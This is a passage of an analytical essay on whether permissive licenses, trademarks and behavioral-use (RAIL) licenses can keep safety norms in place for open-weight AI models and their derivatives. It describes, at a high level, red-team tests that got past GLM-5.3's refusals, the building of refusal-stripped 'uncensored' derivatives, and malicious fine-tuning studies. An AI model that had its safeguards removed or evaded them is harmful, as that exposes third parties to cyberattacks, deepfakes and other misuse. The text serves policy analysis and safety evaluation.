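# Can reputation and naming alone preserve safety norms under permissive licenses?

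## What does a permissive license give away, and what does the developer keep?

A permissive license is a short legal text in which the owner of a work lets anyone use, change and share it, and requires little more than keeping a notice attached. Programmers have shared code on such terms for decades. In *The MIT License, Line by Line*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2016) called the MIT License, which is 171 words long, the most popular open-source license.

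AI developers now release models under these same licenses. Many also make safety commitments, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, training it to refuse certain requests, and publishing rules for its use. Such a commitment is a safety norm when the developer expects others to keep it too. A permissive license doesn't require anyone who takes the model to follow these norms. The developer does keep the model's name, and with it the power to decide which versions to endorse. Whether the name and its reputation can preserve safety norms that the license doesn't enforce depends partly on the law and partly on who is choosing the model and why.

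### Weights, forks and derivatives

A language model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines weights as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. If the developer lets the public download the weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it without asking the developer.

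Open-weight models can run without exotic hardware. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of these two models has 116.8 billion weights in a file of about 61 gigabytes and fits on a single high-end graphics chip. The smaller runs on machines with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory. Training the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours, but users can copy it by downloading the file.

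Whoever has the file can also change it. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples, which changes the weights and how the model behaves. Merging combines the weights of several models into one, and compression stores each weight with less precision so that the model needs less memory. Any model made from another's weights in these ways is a derivative. A fork is a version that someone other than the original developer maintains separately, rather than a one-off upload. Derivatives can have derivatives of their own. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes open-weight models as often the product of many stages of modification and redistribution across several jurisdictions.

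Safeguards come in two forms. The first is behavior trained into the weights, such as refusing to explain how to make a weapon. Anyone who downloads the weights gets this behavior, though later training can alter it. The second is a filter that runs alongside the model and checks its inputs and outputs. Someone running the weights is not obliged to run the filter too. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI warned that some businesses would have to add safeguards themselves to match the protections around its own hosted products.

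### Three families of license

Under a permissive license such as MIT, BSD or Apache 2.0, the recipient may do nearly anything with the work. The *Apache License 2.0*, as cataloged by SPDX, is the most explicit about these permissions. Each contributor grants a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright license to reproduce the work, prepare derivatives and distribute both. Those who redistribute the work must include a copy of the license, keep the existing notices and mark any files they have changed. They may put their own modifications under different terms, and the license doesn't list any forbidden uses.

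A behavioral-use license also permits reuse, but it forbids listed uses and requires anyone who redistributes the model to impose the same restrictions. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) are the best-known family of these licenses.

The remaining group is custom commercial licenses, which companies write for their own models. The law firm Cooley, in *Unlocking the Weights*, advises clients to check them for limits on commercial use and on volume, branding rules, and bans on using the model to improve a competitor's. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* reports that Meta's license for its Llama models restricts commercial use above certain user numbers, bans training competing models, and sets limits by geography and type of use. This group overlaps with the behavioral-use family, since a custom license can also list forbidden uses.

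The analyst Stephen O'Grady surveyed 68 models in May 2026 and found 40 that were not closed, according to TechTarget. Half of the 40 were in a tier called "open weights" and half in "weights available", where restrictions on use may apply. Some prominent developers have been moving toward permissive licenses. The Chinese company DeepSeek restricted the use of its early releases but has since switched to the MIT license, and the chipmaker NVIDIA is replacing its custom license with a permissive one on several model families.

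All of these licenses share a weakness, which is that copyright may not protect model weights. Michael Dolan, who heads legal programs at the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, told TechTarget that a file of weights is "basically data" and contains no copyrightable work. If courts agree, a license that rests on copyright alone will be hard to enforce, whatever its terms. A right in a name would be unaffected, because it is separate from any right in the weights.

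### What the standard texts provide about names

Copyright covers copying, changing and distributing a work. A trademark is a name or sign that tells buyers who stands behind a product. *Trademarks*, a chapter in Producing OSS, a handbook on running open-source projects, says that trademark law "is about what you may publicly call things". In the handbook's example, the Debian project was free to modify and ship the code for Mozilla's Firefox browser, but it could not meet Mozilla's conditions for using the name, so it shipped the browser as "Iceweasel".

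Permission to copy does not include permission to use the name, though some standard licenses make this clearer than others. The bluntest wording is in clause 3 of *The 3-Clause BSD License*, as published by the Open Source Initiative. Without written permission, nobody may use the names of the copyright holder or the contributors "to endorse or promote products derived from this software". This is a condition of the copyright permission, so anyone who breaks it risks losing the right to copy. The clause also protects names that are not trademarks, such as that of a graduate student who contributed some code.

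Section 6 of Apache 2.0, by contrast, grants no permission to use the licensor's trade names, trademarks or product names, except "for reasonable and customary use in describing the origin of the Work". This exception is important for AI models because developers usually have to name the parent model to describe a derivative. It resembles what lawyers call nominative use, which is the truthful use of another's trademark to refer to that owner's product, as in "based on X". The Apache Software Foundation, which wrote the license, tells those who build on its projects to offer derivatives under their own trademarks.

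*The MIT License*, as published by the Open Source Initiative, does not mention names, trademarks or endorsement. It grants permission to deal in the software, so it does not give away the name, but a newcomer who reads the whole license would not learn that a separate right exists. In *Trademark Undefined Behavior*, Mitchell treats this as a gap in how programmers learn about licensing. He and his colleagues had discussed whether their own model license should abandon trademark rights in the software's name, which would have made it more permissive. No common open license does that. Companies that give their code away, most famously Red Hat, rely heavily on keeping the name, and Mitchell counts it as a large part of what they withhold.

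The newest license, OpenMDW (Open Model, Data and Weights), follows MIT in not mentioning trademarks. The Linux Foundation developed it with Amazon, Meta, IBM, Microsoft and others because a model release bundles weights, code, data and documentation, and software licenses did not clearly cover them all. In *For Approval*, Dolan (2026) submitted version 1.1 to the Open Source Initiative, the body that approves open-source licenses, in August 2026. The license grants permission to deal in the materials without restriction, "including" under copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights. TechTarget summarizes the position as "Trademark rights are excluded". That is surely the intention, but the license only leaves trademarks off the list, and a lawyer could argue that "including" means the list is not exhaustive. Wind River's *Open Weights Permissive License* prevents that argument by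 expressly granting "no trademark or publicity rights". The custom license NVIDIA is now leaving also had an express clause, worded almost the same as section 6 of Apache. By switching to OpenMDW, NVIDIA gives up that clause but keeps its rights to its names.

The notice requirement in permissive licenses can weaken the link between a developer's name and a model's safety. Recipients must keep the original copyright notice, so the developer's name stays in every properly licensed derivative, including one whose maker has trained the refusals away. Apache 2.0 requires people who alter files to say that they did so, but not what they altered. MIT doesn't require this, and Dolan lists the lack of such a requirement in OpenMDW among its differences from Apache. A person who opens the folder of a modified model may therefore find the original developer's notice and no sign that anyone has changed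 the weights.

### Why nobody can take the weights back

When a company hosts a model, it keeps the weights on its own machines and customers send it requests. The company can tighten a filter overnight, watch for abuse, cut off a customer or shut the model down. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties that set downloadable weights apart. Two of them are that the developer can no longer rescind access and can no longer monitor or moderate use. The other three are broader access, easier customization and the ability to run the model locally, which are the reasons people want open weights.

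In April 2024 a team at Microsoft released a model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later. The developers explained in a public post, which Android Authority reproduced, that they had "accidentally missed" a required step, toxicity testing. By then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could now remove it from the internet. The developer wanted to follow the ordinary norm of testing before release, but withdrawing the official copy did not remove the others.

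A revocable license would not have changed much, because revocation works only against people the developer can find and is willing to sue. OpenAI acknowledged that after gpt-oss was released, an attacker could fine-tune its refusals away, and the company could not add protections or revoke access. By contrast, the owner of a name can object to each new release that uses it, and can withdraw approval from a version at any time, even if that version stays in circulation.

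### Trademarks, certification marks, labels and endorsements

"The name" and "a safety label" can refer to four kinds of sign that give a buyer different information, though people often speak of them as one thing.

A trademark identifies who is responsible for a product. In Mitchell's example, a buyer whose Logitech mouse breaks within a week thinks less of Logitech and remembers that on the next shopping trip. Mitchell adds that Logitech does not violate trademark law by putting its own brand on a defective mouse, but somebody else would by putting that brand on a mouse Logitech had no part in, whatever its quality. Likewise, a developer does not violate trademark law by putting its own name on an unsafe model.

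The owner of a certification mark usually does not make the products that carry it, but lets others use the mark after confirming that their products meet a published standard, as with the UL safety mark on a toaster. A compliance label is any statement or badge indicating that a product meets a standard, such as "dishwasher safe" on the bottom of a mug, whether or not the law protects the label or anyone independent has checked the claim. Every certification mark is therefore also a compliance label, but most of what a developer might write on a model's download page, such as "safety-tested", is only a compliance label. An endorsement expresses a person's or organization's approval, like a tennis player's for a racket, and need not refer to any standard.

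### Two meanings of "survive"

A safety norm can survive under a permissive license in two senses. In the narrow sense, it survives if the products that carry the developer's name still meet it. In the broad sense, it survives if everything people build from the weights meets it. A developer can succeed completely in the narrow sense while hundreds of derivatives under other names behave however their makers choose. Control of the name directly affects survival in the narrow sense. It can affect survival in the broad sense only by influencing the people who build on the weights, and those people want different things.

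Imagining three types of user helps sort the evidence. The types are not a finding about how users divide, and the same person may fit different types on different days.

A hospital administrator who wants a model with its safeguards intact, but has no means of testing one, relies on the model's name. She could be deceived by a derivative with weakened refusals that uses the original's name or one close enough to pass for it. A protected name can help her avoid this, provided that the developer has kept its own version up to standard.

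A programmer who needs a model to sort invoices, by contrast, picks whatever is cheap and fast, and would accept a safe version as readily as an unsafe one. He has no use for the information in an accurate name. He ends up with safeguards if the convenient version happens to have them, or if someone else, such as the model's host or his client, requires them.

The third user wants the safeguards gone. Trademark law doesn't help here because this user isn't confused about what the derivative is and prefers it for that reason. Honest naming may even help this user, since a model is easier to find when its maker advertises it as free of refusals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* counts thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Any resulting harm may fall on people who had no part in choosing the model and never saw its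 name.

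## What happens to a model's safeguards once others can modify it?

Anyone who wants a model without its safeguards can usually download one, because other people have already removed them and posted the results. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "uncensored" or with another term meaning that the safeguards were gone, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), a piece for the news site Transformer.

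### How many there are, and how changes spread

A security researcher who scanned Hugging Face on November 26, 2026 found 3,273,389 public models, according to Faisal (2026) in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. By that count, about one model in 500 is openly labelled as lacking safeguards.

The ratio is rough. The two counts are four months apart, and the total includes many models that never had refusals to lose, such as image classifiers. One modified model can also appear several times, once for each level of compression, which inflates the 6,500. But that count misses copies on private servers and models whose refusals were removed but that weren't tagged. The share matters less than it seems to, since one good modified version of a capable model can serve everyone who wants it.

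Changes to a model also pass to whatever people build from it. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million models from Hugging Face and linked derivatives to their parents in family trees. One tree begins with a language model from IBM and contains 147 models over five generations. Eighteen of them, five fine-tuned and thirteen compressed, derive directly from IBM's original. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, have derivatives of their own, so the other 128 models all descend from those two. If either had lost some of its refusals, everyone building on it would have started from the weakened version.

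These trees are built from documentation, so they omit any derivative whose maker didn't name the parent. Laufer and colleagues found that model cards, the pages on which makers describe a model and its risks, get shorter from parent to derivative and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. Licenses also shift toward permissive terms that sometimes depart from the parent's.

### How well GLM-5.3's safeguards held

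In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, launched GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that the company had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. According to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), Z.ai says it then held back the weights for two weeks to finish its safety work. Of these protections, only the training is certain to be included when someone downloads the weights.

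Anthropic, an American competitor that keeps its own weights closed, tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them in 64% to 100% of attempts in simulated tests, depending on which of several simple techniques they used. Anthropic's researchers also made a version with the refusals removed. Vonk reports that it refused only 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, compared with more than 90% for the original, and did no worse on science questions. So users don't seem to lose much ability by choosing the modified version. Other people had posted modified versions within days of GLM-5.3's release.

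The same attempts failed against Anthropic's own Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison slightly favors Anthropic, because some of the techniques need more access than customers of a hosted model have. But withholding that access is itself a protection, which a developer gives up by publishing the weights.

Losing the refusals matters more when the model is capable. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 wrote complete, working attack code for known flaws in a browser component in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders because of such abilities, did so in 56. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated GLM-5.3 lower, about four months behind the best American models. That lag is consistent with an earlier finding by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that GLM-5.3's predecessor trailed the leading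 closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

Not everyone draws the same conclusion from these results. Vonk points out that Anthropic profits if buyers come to think closed models are safer. On October 6, more than a month after the model's weights came out, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert noted that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against the most alarming forecasts, but a month is a short time, and an attacker who runs a private copy leaves no records with the developer. The harm from image models is better documented. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that modified open-weight models have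 become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

### What OpenAI tried before it released gpt-oss

A year before GLM-5.3, OpenAI tried to find out in advance what an attacker could achieve by modifying gpt-oss. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, calls the approach malicious fine-tuning. The researchers trained the model, as an attacker would, to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they used tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they used "capture the flag" challenges, which are hacking contests on practice systems.

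In both fields, the modified gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below "High", a danger threshold in the company's safety framework. It might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available from other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI counted these findings among its reasons for releasing gpt-oss.

This case for release doesn't depend on the safeguards lasting. OpenAI assumed that someone would try to misuse the weights and asked how bad the outcome could be. That seems to me the right question for any developer about to publish weights, but the answer soon goes out of date. OpenAI's answer covered two fields, depended on how hard its own team tried, and was relative to the models available in August 2025. It is also reassuring only while the model is fairly weak. A developer running the same test on GLM-5.3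 would have started with a model nearly as good as Mythos Preview at writing attack code.

### Why a test of the original says little about its derivatives

A safety evaluation measures one file of weights. Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the result does not apply to the files people derive from it. A model that passed may have derivatives that would have failed, and no mechanism exists for evaluating them before people use them. The gap between what evaluators tested and what people run widens with each generation. Toh and Jain use this to argue for keeping the most capable models off the open market, but their point about testing does not depend on that remedy.

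Three weeks after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed" and its general abilities as similar to those of an American model from the previous December. A company considering a fine-tuned GLM-5.2 for its help desk can learn roughly how able the model is from this assessment, but not what the fine-tuned version will refuse, because refusals are among the easiest things to change with further training. Even the ability rating is only a starting point, since whoever modified the model may have trained it to do more.

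Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Toh and Jain cite experiments by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training even when the data was harmless. A hospital that trains a model on its own discharge notes could therefore make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, and would find out only by testing for it.

Developers can make tampering harder, but according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. One promising approach is to leave dangerous material out of the original training data, so the model has less harmful knowledge to unlock. Several teams have greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons this way, though a team led by OpenAI's Eric Wallace found one version of the method ineffective on gpt-oss. The approach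 looks less promising for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, and it does little to help refusals survive modification. The paper also recommends testing models under tampering before release, much as OpenAI did.

### Why people want models that don't refuse

People who make and use these models say most of the demand is innocent. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals and calls safety training "censorship", told Stokel-Walker that removal only turns a model into "an answering machine". He also says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. He gives no figures there and has an interest in the answer, but the claim is plausible. Security professionals investigating vulnerabilities ask for the same things an attacker would, and a model often can't tell the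 two apart. Evaluators also need unrestricted models. Vonk notes that both CAISI and Anthropic switched off the American models' safeguards to measure what those models could do.

The critics mostly accept that such uses exist. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, grants that unrestricted models help defenders and that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves. He worries that mass distribution makes these models available to everyone else without that work. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks, particularly because nobody can control a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped lay the scientific basis for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He would like researchers to look for ways to customize models without removing nearly every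 restriction.

Nobody in this dispute has figures on how people use the models. Even if Weidmann is right about most users, how much damage the rest can do depends more on the underlying model's abilities than on the proportion of bad users.

### Names that advertise the missing safeguards

Makers of these derivatives often state plainly what they have done. Many of Stokel-Walker's examples keep the original model's name and version number and add a word such as "uncensored" or "unrestricted". Users can correctly learn from the name which model's abilities the derivative has inherited and that its refusals are gone. Nobody is likely to mistake it for the developer's official release.

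An accurate name of this kind helps the hospital administrator avoid the model. It helps someone looking for a model without safeguards just as much, since typing the word into Hugging Face's search box brings up a list. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* supports its statement about thousands of such models with links to two such searches. Removing the developer's name would make the list less informative, but searching for the other word would still bring it up.

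Some makers go further and publish test results. One advertises that its version of GLM-5.3 refuses just 7.5% of harmful requests. That figure would embarrass an ordinary developer, but this maker uses it as a selling point, and makers can earn a good reputation by removing refusals thoroughly. In October, Hugging Face took down another model from the same maker that was marketed explicitly for cyberattacks, but left others up.

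People who seek out these models also trust a label that may not have been checked. The scan that Faisal describes found five malicious files, with 2,428 downloads between them. The largest campaign consisted of two models labeled "uncensored", each containing a hidden Windows program.

A derivative with an unremarkable name is the harder case for the administrator. Suppose someone fine-tunes a well-known model to summarize medical notes, names it after the original and the task, and weakens its refusals without noticing. That name is accurate too, and it gives her no reason to be careful. She could check the model card, but Laufer and colleagues found that about a third of the models on Hugging Face didn't have one.

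## Do responsible AI licenses hold better than permissive ones?

Training the refusals out of a model released under the MIT License or Apache 2.0 does not violate the license. Behavioral-use licenses list forbidden uses, which gives the developer legal grounds to object to some of the ways people may use the modified model.

Responsible AI licenses protect a developer's safety norms better on paper than in practice. Their restrictions rarely appear in the applications people build on a model, and they are hard to enforce even when they do.

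### How a RAIL license works

The idea of Responsible AI Licenses dates from 2018. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) made the fullest early case for it. By then, companies and governments had published dozens of ethical guidelines for AI, but nobody could enforce them. The paper argued that a license could turn a guideline into a legally enforceable condition.

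The paper includes a sample license adapted from Apache 2.0. Like Apache 2.0, it grants a worldwide, royalty-free copyright license to reproduce the work, make derivatives and distribute both. In return, recipients agree not to use the work, or anything derived from it, for certain purposes, including spreading propaganda and imitating a person's likeness to damage their reputation.

This promise covers the recipient and any third party under the recipient's control. To reach other people, the license also requires anyone who distributes any part of the work to include a complete copy of the license. The restrictions can therefore follow a model as it passes from one distributor to the next, but if a single distributor leaves out the license, later recipients may not learn about them.

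If a recipient breaks the terms, the licensor may end the license and demand that the recipient return or destroy all copies. The licensor may also post a prominent notice of the violation on its website for a year as a reputational penalty. Contractor and colleagues suggested that developers might also keep shared public lists of violations, but doubted that naming and shaming would achieve much alone. They conceded that an independent developer would struggle to take a large corporation to court. Cutting off a customer's access is much easier than suing, but only a developer that hosts the model can do it.

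Some of the forbidden uses in the paper are based on a model's known weaknesses. The example clause for a weather model trained on data from the northeastern United States forbids forecasts for anywhere else. The clause for an image-captioning model forbids using it to aid visually impaired people, whom a wrong caption could harm. A company's lawyer could apply either clause without much trouble. But an older software license required people to use the software "for Good, not Evil", and the paper points out that most users can persuade themselves they comply.

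Licenses now in use fall between these extremes. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) sorts 77 clauses from seven licenses into 22 kinds of restriction. Almost all the licenses ban discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, and some also ban medical or military uses. A license is called OpenRAIL if it has restrictions like these but otherwise allows unlimited use, modification and distribution, including commercially.

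None of the 22 kinds of restriction forbids removing a model's safeguards, so someone who removes the refusals and posts the result with the license attached may have complied with every term. The breach comes later, when a user does something the license prohibits, probably on a private computer where the developer can't see it.

### The proposal for a "viral" safety license

Vendrov and Kozak made a more ambitious proposal in *A Viral License for AI Safety*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Their model was the GPL, a software license that lets anyone use, change and share a program but requires anyone who distributes software containing GPL code to release all of it on compatible terms. People call the license viral because this condition still applies after any number of copying steps. Since most AI research builds on earlier code and models, Vendrov and Kozak wondered whether a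 license could spread safety practices in the same way.

Many of the suggested clauses govern how developers work. Anyone building on the licensed code or models might have to attack their own system to look for weaknesses, accept an outside audit, or show a new model to an independent safety researcher before release. Another clause would make very successful companies share some of their earnings. A committee of respected researchers could rule on violations, perhaps with the help of an automated test, with the courts as a last resort.

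These duties are much closer to what a developer means by a safety norm than a list of forbidden uses is. People who accept them also have to do more. One commenter objected that large companies take great care to avoid GPL software and write their own versions instead. Someone replied that the GPL threatens a company's ability to keep its software proprietary, whereas most of the safety clauses would add only a small overhead. The exception was a clause allowing later versions of the license to add duties, since companies might feel they were giving an outsider control over their future. Another commenter liked the idea but thought it would be very hard to write principles clear enough for a lawyer to tell whether an employer was obeying them.

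I find the objection about avoidance persuasive, and it is stronger for models than it was for code. A company that dislikes a safety clause doesn't need to build a replacement if it can download a comparable model under Apache 2.0.

### How widely developers adopted use restrictions

RAIL licenses spread quickly at first. On Hugging Face, McDuff and colleagues found 209 of them in September 2022 and 41,700 in January 2024, when only Apache 2.0 was more common. Much of the growth came from image generators, because the popular Stable Diffusion models and many of their derivatives used a RAIL license. RAIL licenses ranked fourth by downloads.

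The share of models under responsible AI licenses (RAILs) has fallen by about half since the 2024 count. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, put it at 12.1% of licensed models, compared with 61.5% for open-source licenses. The paper describes adoption as increasing, and the number of models under RAILs did grow, to about 78,000. But the paper defined RAILs more broadly than the 2024 count did, including custom licenses such as Meta's for Llama, so the share would probably have fallen further under a consistent definition.

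Neither count gives extra weight to the models people use most. The best source on those models is *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which covers the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. Of these, 61.4% had permissive licenses. Another 17.8% had custom licenses that included an acceptable-use policy, and 3.4% were Google's Gemma models, which had a separate one.

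| Date | Models counted | Share with use restrictions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Licensed models on Hugging Face | 1% (209) | McDuff and colleagues (2024) |
| January 2023 | Licensed models on Hugging Face | 10% (4,035) | McDuff and colleagues (2024) |
| January 2024 | 174,163 licensed models | 24.0% (41,700) | McDuff and colleagues (2024) |
| 2025 | Almost 650,000 licensed models | 12.1% (about 78,000), broader definition | McDuff and colleagues (2025) |
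| January 2026 | 500 most-downloaded models | 21.2% (106), broader definition | Chae and colleagues |

The last row covers a different group of models, so it doesn't show a recovery. It does show that restrictions are still fairly common among popular models, mainly because a few large developers wrote their own licenses.

### Whether the restrictions reach applications

A use restriction can influence people only if they learn of it. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced licenses from datasets to the models trained on them, and from those models to the applications that use them. They linked datasets to models using what model makers declare on Hugging Face. To link models to applications, they searched GitHub for programs that name one of the models and analyzed the code to confirm that it calls the model. They then used a scanner to read the license label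 in each program's repository.

The researchers identified 232,270 chains involving 3,120 datasets, 5,556 models and 24,076 applications. They grouped the licenses into categories, one for permissive licenses and another for machine-learning licenses such as OpenRAIL and Meta's Llama license. They measured survival in the 87,639 chains where the dataset, model and application all had a recognizable license.

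Applications built on models with machine-learning licenses kept that category of license only 4.2% of the time, and most of the others had a permissive license instead. StarCoder, a model that writes computer code, has a machine-learning license, but 314 of the 321 applications built on it with a known license did not have one. Permissive licenses were kept from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases. That rate covers two steps, dataset to model and model to application, while the 4.2% covers only the second. Over both steps, though, every category of license with real obligations was kept less than 7% of the time.

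The 95.1% figure for permissive licenses mostly reflects habit. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit by the same team, found that 91.1% of application licenses were permissive. A programmer who puts MIT on everything without reading the model's license will be counted as preserving a permissive license and dropping a restrictive one. The figure also doesn't measure whether applications keep the notices that permissive licenses require.

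A missing label also doesn't prove a violation. A programmer can put an application's own code under MIT and include the model's terms in a separate file, as many machine-learning licenses require. This probably explains few of the losses, because the 2025 audit scanned all the license and notice files it could find in each repository and still recorded a survival rate of 0.4%. A better justification is that many of these applications don't contain the weights. They download them from Hugging Face, where the original license is still on the model's page, and whether the application must repeat the terms depends on how the license defines distribution.

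The studies also don't measure what people do with the applications. If the invoice programmer leaves out StarCoder's license, he has probably harmed nobody, but his client will see a permissive label and have no reason to suspect that some uses are prohibited. The 2026 sample covers only popular models and public code. It also excludes models that don't declare their training data, because the researchers couldn't build a chain without it, and only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare theirs.

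Licenses are kept more often when one model is derived from another. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative models and found a different license in about 15% of them. That figure covers all licenses, including permissive ones that a derivative's maker has little reason to change. When the license did change, it usually moved from restrictive terms toward permissive or copyleft ones (copyleft licenses, such as the GPL, require derivatives to stay open). Derivatives that dropped the Gemma license most often adopted Apache 2.0 or MIT, even though Gemma's terms require distributors to give every recipient a copy of the agreement.

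Relabeling a model hides any rights Google has in it without canceling them. A hospital administrator who finds a Gemma derivative under Apache 2.0 would reasonably conclude she could use it for anything. Laufer and colleagues infer that the pull toward openness outweighs developers' fear of legal action.

### Stable Diffusion and deepfakes

Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators from Stability AI, became the most prominent test of behavioral-use licensing through its OpenRAIL-M license. The license for version 2 forbids using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", which clearly includes making sexual images of real people without their consent.

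People have since made many derivatives to imitate real people. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Some of the people depicted were not well known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. A user could make such a model on a consumer computer in about 15 minutes, from as few as 20 pictures.

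That total includes derivatives of several image generators, so the researchers labeled derivatives of two of them by hand. They judged 810 of 10,991 Stable Diffusion derivatives to be deepfake models, and 1,271 of 4,358 derivatives of Flux, a newer rival from Black Forest Labs. About 96% of the deepfake models for the two families depicted women. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the surge after Flux's release to better images and cheaper customization, so the lower share for Stable Diffusion may not be due to its license.

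The license didn't prevent any of this, though we can't tell from the numbers how much worse things would have been under the MIT license. Not every deepfake model breaches the terms quoted above, because they restrict uses. A model of a famous actor may comply until somebody uses it to harass her. Many of the tags and descriptions hinted at sexual content, and the hosting sites had their own rules about depicting real people. But the people most likely to misuse these models were looking for what the license forbids, so it was unlikely to deter them.

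### Whether a court would enforce the terms

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, call image generators a perfect test case for enforcement. They found that model makers had suspended some accounts on hosted services, but none had sought money or a court order against anyone for breaking its terms of use. In May 2025, McDuff and colleagues still described responsible-use clauses as untested in court.

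The main legal obstacle is uncertainty about whether copyright protects model weights, which also affects permissive licenses. Henderson and Lemley think a court could treat weights as purely functional. A copyright license permits something the law would otherwise forbid. If copying the weights is already lawful, nobody needs the license, and the developer gains little by withdrawing it.

The developer could still argue that the license is a contract, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who gets the weights from a third party without seeing the terms may owe the developer nothing. Chae and colleagues add that American courts have generally been skeptical of terms that a user could reach only through a link. Federal copyright law also preempts, or overrides, some claims under state law. Some courts won't enforce a contract that forbids copying that copyright law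 allows, so the outcome can depend on where the developer sues.

If these arguments are right, a RAIL license gives the developer little more power than the MIT license does. It might support a contract claim against someone who knowingly accepted the terms and then broke them, but the developer would first have to discover the breach. McDuff and colleagues report that existing software can detect that a program uses a restricted model but is much less able to detect whether the use is forbidden. They suggest marking models or their outputs so investigators can trace them, and giving the public somewhere to report violations.

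Governments can act against misuse without relying on the license. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney used California's law against unfair business practices to sue the operators of websites that had made sexual images of people without their consent using modified open models. Henderson and Lemley generally prefer relying on the law, and want legislators to decide which uses of AI are harmful, partly because companies also write terms that hold back competitors and good-faith researchers.

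California's AI Transparency Act backs license terms with a statute. Certain AI developers must include a hidden disclosure in generated content and require licensees to keep that function working. A developer that learns a licensee has disabled it must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Henderson and Lemley cite the act as a sign that policymakers rely too heavily on licenses. But the statute itself imposes the duty to stop, so that duty may be enforceable even where copyright law doesn't make the license enforceable. Once weights are on thousands of private computers, the developer would still have to find out who had disabled the disclosure.

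### Deterrence without lawsuits

Supporters of these licenses argue that they can also influence companies outside court. Contractor and colleagues point out that large organizations have lawyers who review the license of every tool their engineers want to use. Those lawyers will tend to steer the company away from forbidden uses because a lawsuit would be expensive. Even when it's unclear how a judge would rule, a cautious lawyer may still avoid the risk.

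The other part of the reply is that licenses can shape norms. Developers use them to state which uses they consider irresponsible, and if enough developers list the same uses, others may come to agree. Chae and colleagues accept that enforcement is difficult but argue that use policies can establish common expectations without it. They would reinforce those policies by having users acknowledge safety information before downloading, encouraging communities to report misuse, and asking hosts to remove models repeatedly linked to it. One commenter on the viral license argued more modestly that even an unenforceable license would put a reminder about safety at the top of every project.

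The evidence on survival doesn't refute the argument about deterrence. Jewitt's team examined public code, but a deterred company leaves no code to examine because it never builds the forbidden product. I know of no study that has measured how often this happens. However, a company with careful lawyers can also switch to a model under Apache 2.0, which weakens the argument. If it then builds the same product, the license has changed only whose model it uses. Deterrence would work better if most good models had similar restrictions, but developers have not been moving in that direction.

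### Developers who have dropped their restrictions

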